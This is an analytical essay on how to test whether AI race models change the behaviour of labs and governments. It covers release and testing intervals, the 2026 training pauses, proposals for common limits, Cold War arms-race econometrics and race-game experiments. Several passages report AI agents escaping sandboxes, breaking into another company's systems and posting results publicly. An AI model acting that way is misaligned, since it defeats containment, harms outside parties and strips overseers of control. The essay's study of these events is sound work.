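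Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for a 2026 model, and days of testing before release have become a poorer measure of care. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods and misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. In one case it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted results on a public website. OpenAI suspended internal access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. If a lab moved effort from testing before release to monitoring afterwards, anyone who counted only the days before release would wrongly conclude that it had cut its safety work.

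### Release intervals and the size of each step

How sharply OpenAI's releases appear to have accelerated depends on which models count, so the tester has to decide what counts as a release before looking at the dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o 14 months later, in May 2024. Between September 2024 and February 2025 it released the first version of o1, then o3-mini and GPT-4.5. Counting GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, splits the 14-month gap into gaps of eight and six months, which makes the acceleration look less sharp.

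Shorter intervals can also mean smaller steps, which might need less testing. Suppose a lab used to make one large release a year and test it for 26 weeks, and now makes six small ones a year that add up to the same progress. If testing should be proportional to step size, each small release needs a little over four weeks. A lab that tested each one for only a week would still have cut its testing by more than three-quarters.

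The size of a step depends on how one measures it. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Pretraining loss alone would therefore show hardly any step between them.

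On the same index, o3 scores 149, only 6.5 points above o1. This gives some support to the "smaller steps" defence for o3, which testers had only days to examine. But a fair comparison would also need the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a model that gains only a few points on a general index might still gain a dangerous new skill.

Frequent releases fit every race model, but cheaper computing or better training methods would also produce them, so they can't be used to distinguish a race from ordinary technical progress.

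### Safety reports and clauses about rivals

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier release and listed six products for which it had done so. One was deep research, which launched on 2 February 2025, about three weeks before its safety report came out. The day before making the promise, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. A tester should count the days from launch to report for every model, including those a company exempts.

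Late reports are still weak evidence for a race model. In these models, a lab cuts safety because precautions slow it down, but a report published after launch delays the lab very little. Timing also doesn't measure quality, since a thin report on launch day would score better than a thorough one three weeks later.

The framework's clause about rivals is more directly relevant to the models. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

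OpenAI's clause is a one-way reaction function, because a careless rival can lower OpenAI's requirements but a careful one doesn't raise them. Anthropic's current policy can work in both directions. OpenAI's clause fits the general idea that rivals lower each other's standards, but not the mechanism in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the second team overtakes the leader by being less safe. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements only part of the way to a rival's, so OpenAI can't use it to undercut that rival.

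A clause only permits an adjustment, and a company might never make one. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment helps because it would give a tester a public date for the clause's first use.

### Models held back in 2026

The best evidence against convergence on racing comes from the second half of 2026. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back Astra, its next major model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it did this because its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July, and because Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of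 hacking ability, at which OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, however, it had disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, after two incidents of its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed incidents reported in late July. It may already have begun when Anthropic said none was needed, so public statements are a poor way to date what a lab does.

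More pauses followed. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On 30 November, Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lotz added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

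These pauses contradict the simplest prediction, that close rivals always go as fast as they can. They do little to distinguish between the more careful models, which all predict more caution when disaster seems more likely, and the July incidents gave both companies a reason to think it was. Two pauses within weeks of each other fit both Fudenberg and Koh's model, which allows a sudden switch from racing to pacing, and Gan's model, in which labs cut their research when a rival does.

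At the same time, more than 1,100 employees of four large developers signed a letter asking for a way to slow development, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the US government had itself delayed some releases. Any of these could have led a company to show restraint even if it had never used a race model.

The announced length of a pause can also greatly overstate the delay it causes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that a six-week pause puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Six weeks would be half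 of a three-month lead, while three days would be about 3 per cent of it. In the same model, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay changed a company's plans. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A separate comment on the post mentions other costly steps the company has taken, including moving researchers to safety work. Anthropic hasn't published its schedule from before the decision, which would show whether the delay changed its plans.

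A company may use a model internally even if the public can't. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI researchers who say that labs have often not applied safeguards to internal models. A lab could therefore look restrained from outside while using an unreleased model to speed up its research. This resembles the hidden racing that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

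Comparing 2025 with 2026 is also difficult because the evidence of cuts came from insiders who spoke to a newspaper, while most of the evidence of restraint came from the companies. Companies announce pauses but rarely disclose the tests they skipped, so some of the apparent turn from haste to caution may only reflect a change in who was reporting.

### Spending on safety

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. If the monitored inference took a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would take 5 per cent of the total. In July 2023, OpenAI promised one team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, for research on controlling superintelligence. The two figures are easy to confuse, but they measure different things, so putting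 them in one series would misleadingly show no change.

Anthropic has moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April 2026, Nolan reports. This takes substantial effort away from products, but we can't calculate the share without knowing the size of the whole engineering staff. Security is also an awkward measure of caution, since a company that cared only about winning would want to stop rivals from stealing its models. The number of safety staff is an imperfect measure too. In August, Axios listed four people with senior safety or ethics roles who had recently left OpenAI, in the same weeks that the company was adding safeguards.

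The new monitoring counts against a prediction that competition keeps pushing safety spending down. It can't test Gan's more interesting prediction, that labs forced to spend more on safety will also put a larger share of their computing power into capability research. Testing that would require data on the shares going to safety and to capability research at the same lab over several years.

### The proposals for a common limit

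Late in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs hold back together, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Each lab would promise not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which is another way to express pretraining loss:

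perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They argued that labs need shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. Constantin points out that they didn't name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

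In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first. Labs could also change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. According to 凤凰网, he wants labs to also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

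The middle objection describes gaming, one of MacKenzie and Bamford's mechanisms of counterperformativity. Loss is a useful research measure while nobody has a reason to distort it, but a limit would give developers a reason to do so.

One would expect labs in a stag hunt to offer to slow down if others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would do better by breaking the agreement, at least without a penalty. But these offers commit a lab to little until someone specifies a limit, and a lab that intended to keep racing could make them too. They are better evidence of what the companies say they believe about one another than of how they behave.

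In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the published loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The figures are also useful for testing, because OpenAI's series goes back to GPT-3.5 and could help to measure leads. The two companies' curves are comparable only if both scored the same text in the same way.

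### Do leaders slow down and laggards cut safety?

Armstrong and colleagues predict that the leader's safety will fall as its lead shrinks, and the testing figures fit this quite well. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months when it had few close rivals, and allowed days to test o3 when it had several.

The events of 2026 are harder to fit to the model, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down while still only a few months apart. For the model to hold, implied enmity must have fallen. That is plausible, because the July incidents made disaster look worse compared with losing to a rival. But nobody had measured enmity beforehand, so the pauses can't test the model.

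There is almost no evidence about laggards. The Financial Times account named Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to keep up with, but the published summaries give no testing times for any of them. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind those of the leading US companies, but there is no public data over time on their testing either. A laggard that announces no pause hasn't necessarily cut safety, because its models may be too weak to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. The lack of evidence is a serious problem because models of AI races give different predictions about whether a distant laggard relaxes or speeds up.

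Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top" in which others copy its safety practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. He accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real". If he is right, safety practices should spread from leading companies to the rest, and sooner to those that compete for the same staff. Comparing the dates of companies' safety policies could test this, but so far the evidence is mostly his own experience.

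### The missing series

The most important series is testing time for every major model at several labs, with the same rule for when testing starts and ends. Release dates are already public, and loss figures can help measure one lab's lead over another, but neither shows whether a lab gave up safety to go faster. Expert opinion can't replace testing data because it measures how worried experts are about racing, not how much racing there is. For example, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

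Besides the number of days each test took, a researcher would need to know the staff and computing power used and the risks covered, and have some measure of how far each model had advanced on the last one. Without this information, automation and smaller advances between models would explain short tests just as well as competition.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) suggests a procedure that would produce part of this record. A lab would file a hash of each checkpoint (a short fingerprint of its exact contents) with an auditor, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The filing would date the start of the test without revealing the model. A legal minimum would make the series less informative in another way, though. With a ten-day minimum, labs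 that would have tested for three days and labs that would have tested for ten would both report ten, so only the time above the minimum would still reflect their own choice.

New filings also can't supply data for the "before" period. Anthropic had put race reasoning into its policy by September 2023, and the only public figure for testing time from before that date is OpenAI's six months for GPT-4. The labs may have records from those years. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and they would be well placed to compile those records.

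## Applying the test to states

Political scientists and economists have spent decades testing whether rival states arm in response to each other, mostly with American and Soviet data. They struggled to find a reaction even with 25 years of budget data. A convergence test is harder because it has to detect a change in that reaction after officials learned the model.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model follows the levels of arms, x and y, of two countries:

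dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms grow. The reaction terms, ky and lx, make a country arm faster when its rival has more arms. The fatigue terms, ax and by, slow it down as its own arms become a burden. The grievance terms, g and h, are constants and represent hostility that would exist even if the rival had no arms.

Arms settle at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. Suppose both countries spend $100 billion a year on arms, a and b are 0.3, k and l are 0.2, and g and h are $10 billion. Each country adds $20 billion in reaction to its rival and $10 billion from grievance, and fatigue takes away $30 billion, so spending stays constant. If k and l rise to 0.4, reaction adds $40 billion, and each budget grows by $20 billion a year at first. By the time both reach $200 billion, they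 are growing by $30 billion a year.

Richardson compared the model with the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains that a country can produce exponential growth alone if its arms industry and armed forces keep pushing budgets up. Two countries can also both be responding to a third. The fatigue coefficients, a and b, could equally measure bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves towards the arsenal it wants.

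Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". An official who learns the equations has a reason to stop and think. The official may then hold back to avoid provoking the rival, which lowers k, or build up first, which raises it.

### What the tests on US and Soviet arms found

The most striking negative result comes from Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, who studied spending on offensive strategic nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1976. They estimated these equations:

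US spending = 7.095 + 0.639 × (US spending the year before) − 0.345 × (Soviet spending the same year)

Soviet spending = 1.835 + 0.933 × (Soviet spending the year before) − 0.057 × (US spending the year before)

In an arms race the last number in each equation should be positive, but both are negative. Neither is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so the data are only weak evidence that either country cut its spending when the other spent more. They also show no sign that either country matched the other's increases, and equations that assumed a delay of two to five years fitted even less well. Kugler and colleagues concluded that domestic pressures and the replacement of old weapons determined the budgets, and that there was no arms race.

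That conclusion is too strong. Last year's budget predicts this year's in almost any government department, even one whose budget first grew because of a rival. Kugler and colleagues' own figures are also consistent with a slow race. Strategic weapons took 12 to 18 per cent of US defence spending between 1951 and 1965 and only 6 or 7 per cent over the next decade, while the Soviet share rose from 3 per cent in the early 1950s to about 13 per cent from 1961 onwards. They treat these opposite movements as evidence against a race, but a country that took 15 years to catch up would produce much the same figures.

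*Differential Paths to Parity* (Ward 1984) found something like this for 1952–78. The budgets alone suggested that the Soviet Union was spending more each year whatever the United States did, but weapons stocks suggested that it was racing to catch up.

Other tests often failed to separate reaction from domestic budgeting. Kugler and colleagues describe one by Charles Ostrom on total defence spending from 1954 to 1975, in which a race model and a model of routine budget growth each did about as well as a random model. In another, on budgets before the Second World War, both explanations fitted equally well. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as having raced and found that spending was independent in most of them. Richardson's equations didn't fit the remaining pairs.

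Some later studies did find a reaction. Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, used a new estimate of Soviet spending, allowed for public opinion, and attributed a very substantial part of the increase in US spending after 1978 to the Soviet estimate. Correa and Kim (1992), in *A Causal Analysis of the Defense Expenditures of the USA and the USSR*, found the reverse asymmetry. Spending in both countries followed inertia, but US spending also followed domestic politics, while Soviet spending followed relations with the United States.

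What researchers count may explain part of the disagreement. Aboughoushe (1992), in *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, argued that an arms race consists of several smaller races over particular weapons. He found that the two countries reacted to each other's warheads on submarines between 1972 and 1987, and on land-based missiles between 1960 and 1971, though not symmetrically. When he added up all strategic warheads for 1967–84, he no longer found an interaction.

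A test for delayed responses can also miss a reaction, because the United States may foresee a Soviet programme and start its own in the same year. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, found that American and Soviet policies resembled those of states that form rational expectations of each other's future behaviour.

Smith warns that, with so many measures and delays to choose from, a researcher can keep searching until some version confirms what he already believed. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan came closest to a stable pattern, between 1962 and 1997, but it seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

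### Did anything change once officials knew the model?

American officials did come to know the idea. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy in December 1962 that he would double the estimated requirement for strategic forces. On 18 September 1967, in a speech quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he argued that a build-up on either side necessarily triggers a reaction on the other, and he blamed this "action-reaction phenomenon" for fuelling the arms race. His exposure to the idea therefore began between those dates, or earlier if he already knew it in 1962 and ignored it.

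A before-and-after comparison of US spending is weak evidence that the idea restrained the United States. By Kugler and colleagues' figures, strategic weapons took 1.2 per cent of US national product in 1961–65 and 0.5 per cent in 1966–70. But the share had already fallen from 1.7 per cent in the 1950s, and the later years include the most expensive part of the Vietnam War. McNamara clearly knew the model, but it didn't determine what he recommended. In the 1967 speech he also endorsed a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China, although by his own argument defences provoke a reaction too.

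No published study seems to have tested whether the reaction changed because officials had learned the model. Ward found that the dynamics of the competition were changing markedly, and Ostrom and Marra found a strong US reaction after 1978, but neither study attributes the change to what officials had read. Researchers have suitable methods for such a test. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, discuss structural stability, or whether an equation's coefficients stay the same over time. But nobody has a dated record of which officials used the model.

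Such a record would have to account for disagreement within a government. Paul Warnke, President Carter's arms control director, argued that unnecessary American weapons would only bring a comparable Soviet response. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that the Soviets built up whether the United States built up or slowed down. Richardson's reaction term for the Soviet Union would be large if Warnke was right and zero if Brown was right, so it makes little sense to give "the United States" a single date of exposure.

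### What to measure for the United States and China

AI has no equivalent of the warhead, which is a fairly clear unit of arms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, but they agree that it could include an arms race in military uses. Anyone applying the test therefore has to choose particular policies, as Aboughoushe chose particular weapons.

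The table gives the sign of the change in each policy that a simple race model predicts as the rival gets closer. These signs are less certain than the models' own results because the table applies models of developers to governments. The sign for rules matches *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that the arms-race narrative limits domestic regulation and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle.

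| Policy | Prediction when the rival gets closer | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on AI | Rises | Economic growth or ordinary industrial policy |
| Controls on exports to the rival | Tighten | Worries about military use, or a trade dispute |
| Licensing and testing rules at home | Loosen | Company lobbying, or a government that dislikes regulation generally |
| Participation in agreements that limit speed | Falls | Distrust over unrelated matters |

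The same signs apply to China, except that it buys advanced chips from abroad instead of restricting their sale, so the natural prediction is that it will spend more on making its own.

Export controls are hard to interpret because they affect the race as well as reflect it. If they slow China down, the American lead grows, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader with a longer lead can take more safety precautions. If they also increase enmity between the two governments, safety falls. A tester who sees tighter controls and unchanged safety rules can't tell whether the controls had no effect or two opposite effects that cancelled out.

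Governments may also become more cautious because they fear AI more, whatever their rival is doing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Let a safe win be worth 1, a catastrophe −C and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Take the simplest case, a laggard that would certainly win if it raced against a pausing leader and certainly lose if it paused. It races if

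0.85 − 0.15C > 1 − W.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the laggard races unless it thinks a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. If W is 0.7, that threshold falls to 3.7 times. So a government that pauses may have come to fear catastrophe more or to value winning less, and a tester needs evidence on both before attributing the pause to a change in what the government expects of its rival.

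### The record of 2025 and 2026

The US government's plans in 2025 mostly fit the simple predictions. *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, recommended removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and enforcing chip export controls more strictly. It also recommended testing the most advanced models for risks to national security, which a state concerned only with speed would have little reason to do.

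US decisions on chip sales fit the race model much less well. In April 2025 the government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July it agreed to allow them again, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue. A state trying to slow its rival would be expected to tighten restrictions, not loosen them. Defenders of the sales replied that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is also a race argument. If a race model can be used to justify both selling chips and blocking them, chip policy can't test it until someone specifies which version of the model they mean.

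In June 2026 the United States took steps that could slow its own companies. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

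These steps contradict the prediction that a state in a race loosens its rules, but they are weaker evidence against racing itself. Anthropic lost sales and its customers lost a tool during the nineteen days without two models, but the company could keep developing the next ones. Export controls are also meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so the withdrawal could have served a race with China as well as caution about the models.

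The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is similarly ambiguous, because it requires safety audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties. That same month, Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A government's leaders can evidently use race language while safety work increases, at least when that work doesn't take much time.

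China's statements of November 2026 also point towards caution. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (凤凰网, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, November 2026).

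If binding rules follow, they will contradict the simple prediction for a state that is trying to catch up. So far there are only announcements, and legislation can promote an industry as well as restrain it. The announcements are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a distant laggard is more careful than a close one, and with a government that has become more afraid of AI. China may also hope to persuade the United States to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they limit that judgement to its public statements and actions.

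Both governments moved towards safety within about six months of each other, the United States first. In Richardson's terms, that could be a reaction, with one government's restraint prompting the other's. It could as easily be a common trend, since the models became more capable over those months and incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face were news everywhere. The Cold War studies had the same difficulty interpreting budgets that rose together.

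### Why states are harder to test than firms

A permutation test can reach a p-value of 0.05 with only six labs. With two states that adopt a model on different dates, only two orders are possible, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Adding Britain, France or India would enlarge the sample, but none of them has incentives much like those of the United States or China.

Even ten years of data would reveal only a large reaction. Kugler and colleagues' US equation, fitted to 25 years of budgets, estimates the reaction with a standard error of 0.196. If AI budgets are equally noisy, ten years would give a standard error of about 0.31. The reaction would then have to exceed about 0.6 to be distinguishable from zero, which means an extra $60 of spending for every $100 the rival spends. With five years on each side of the date of exposure, the reaction would have to change by more than about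 1.2 to be detectable. These figures are optimistic, because five years of data are barely enough to estimate three parameters.

Budgets also leave out most of the activity, since private companies do much of the spending. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a moratorium by citing the head of Alibaba, who had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is evidence about one Chinese company's plans, and whether the Chinese state is racing depends on how far it directed or subsidised those plans.

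Secrecy distorts the test more when the amount hidden changes over time. Kugler and colleagues relied on American intelligence estimates of what Soviet weapons would have cost to build in the United States, and argued that minor distortions wouldn't matter if they were consistent. But a state that starts to race has a reason to hide more. Suppose it spends $10 billion openly and $2 billion in secret, and later spends $8 billion openly and $8 billion in secret. Its open spending has fallen by a fifth while its total has risen by a third, so a tester who relied on public figures would report restraint when the state was speeding up.

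A government reacts to what it believes about its rival, and those beliefs may be secret and wrong. Shishko (1977), in *Defense budget interactions revisited*, re-estimated a model of US, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets with new CIA figures for Soviet spending, and found that the results were no help in choosing American strategy. He recommended studying specific areas of competition and allowing for systematic mistakes, such as the belief in bomber and missile gaps that never existed. For AI, this would mean recording what American officials thought Chinese developers could do at the time of each decision. Historians know what McNamara told Kennedy because a transcript of their private conversation exists, but comparable records from 2026 may stay closed for decades.

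### A claim the evidence could support

Individual decisions offer more data than annual budgets. Export officials decide on many products, including some, such as jet engines, that have little to do with AI. A tester could take officials who had been briefed on a race model and check whether they tightened controls on AI chips after news of Chinese progress more than they tightened controls on other technologies after similar news. This comparison would cancel out any hostility to China that affected all exports equally. If the gap between AI chips and other products appeared only after the briefing, and not among colleagues who missed it, it would be reasonable to say that the model had changed how that office controlled chips.

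A claim of this kind covers one office and one policy, so it would not show that race models caused a race between the United States and China. The officials might also have asked for the briefing because they already wanted tighter controls.

The public record of 2025 and 2026 supports a more modest claim, in which no model plays a role. Both governments have adopted or promised safety measures that a state concerned only with speed would avoid, but neither the accord nor China's November statements limit how fast developers may advance.

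## Testing the effect of a race model by experiment

In an experiment, a researcher can keep the payoffs of a race fixed and randomly choose which participants read a race model. The history of AI companies and governments has no comparable controls. Random assignment makes readers and non-readers equally ambitious on average, and any outside event affects both groups.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on race models. Some researchers have watched people play a race game without varying what they had read about races. Others have varied what people learned about self-interest, or what a game was called, but their games were not races.

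### How people play a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (July 2026), is the most direct study of behaviour in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more at once:

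| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever has taken more steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants knew this maximum, which was the only difference between the three versions of the game.

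The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The average participant chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, although Domingos and Han had predicted in their preregistered plan that people would choose Safe more often at the higher risk. Participants' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their play either.

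The payoffs may be one reason why the risk level made so little difference. Over nine rounds, two participants who always play Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even in the riskiest version. The player can then expect about 99 units at a maximum risk of 90 per cent and 103 at 60 per cent, so the incentive to play Unsafe once was nearly the same in both versions. But two participants who always played Unsafe would have earned about 27 units each at 60 per cent and 7 at 90, so the higher risk should still have discouraged constant Unsafe play.

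Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version later, and its participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions that control for who took part. The researchers ran the three versions on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

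In an exploratory analysis they had not planned in advance, Domingos and Han found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. This is the finding that matters most for race models. In the fullest regression, a participant who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe had an estimated 65 per cent chance after the rival played Unsafe. This looks like the conditional strategy of repeating a rival's last move in Han and colleagues' earlier theoretical model.

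The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title implies. If both players had just played Safe, a one-step lead was associated with a drop in the chance of choosing Unsafe from, say, 50 per cent to about 43 per cent (p = 0.048). This association is not significant when the regression leaves out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.11). For participants who had just played Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. In the type of regression the researchers had registered, the effects of the rival's last move and of position both narrowly miss significance. Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal, since each player's choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the game.

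Even a much stronger result would only show that people behave as race models predict. All participants read the same instructions, which told them they were competing for "technological supremacy". Nobody read a version without race language, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from the wording and how much from the payoffs.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how seven language models played this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. It ranged from 73 to 83 per cent for three Gemini models and was 56 per cent for human players.

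Players with similar averages can play very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. Human players barely distinguished between 60 and 90 per cent, and they varied far more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, the human games covered all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

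Changing the prompt's description of the company executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the most daring also raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. A model that follows instructions should respond to such a description, so this is little evidence of any preference of its own. Pham and colleagues also wrote prompts in which the executive believes either that rival firms do better through mutual restraint or that they gain only at each other's expense. These prompts come very close to assigning a pacing model or a race model, but they report no results for them.

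It is uncertain how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. The seven models may well do better, though several of them are also small, cheap versions.

These results matter for people too, because advice from AI systems could be a new way for them to be exposed to race models. An executive who has never read a race model might ask a language model whether to delay a release, and the answer might draw on race papers in its training data. Two rival companies that consult the same system might both be told that the other is likely to hurry. The choice of system could also matter a good deal if systems differ as much in their advice as in how they play.

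However, playing a game differs from giving advice, and Pham and colleagues didn't test whether people follow an AI model's recommendations. A convergence test could misjudge a company's exposure, because AI systems may have explained a race model to its staff many times even if its documents contain none. In that case, records of staff conversations with AI systems would be better evidence of exposure than policies or speeches.

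### Does learning economics make people less cooperative?

The longest-running research on exposure concerns economics students, whose courses often use a model in which everyone pursues their own interest. The model predicts that people will defect (refuse to cooperate) in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play 267 such games for small sums of real money. Economics majors defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent. A larger share of the economics majors were men, and men defected more often, but a gap of about 17 points remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, year of study and the conditions of play.

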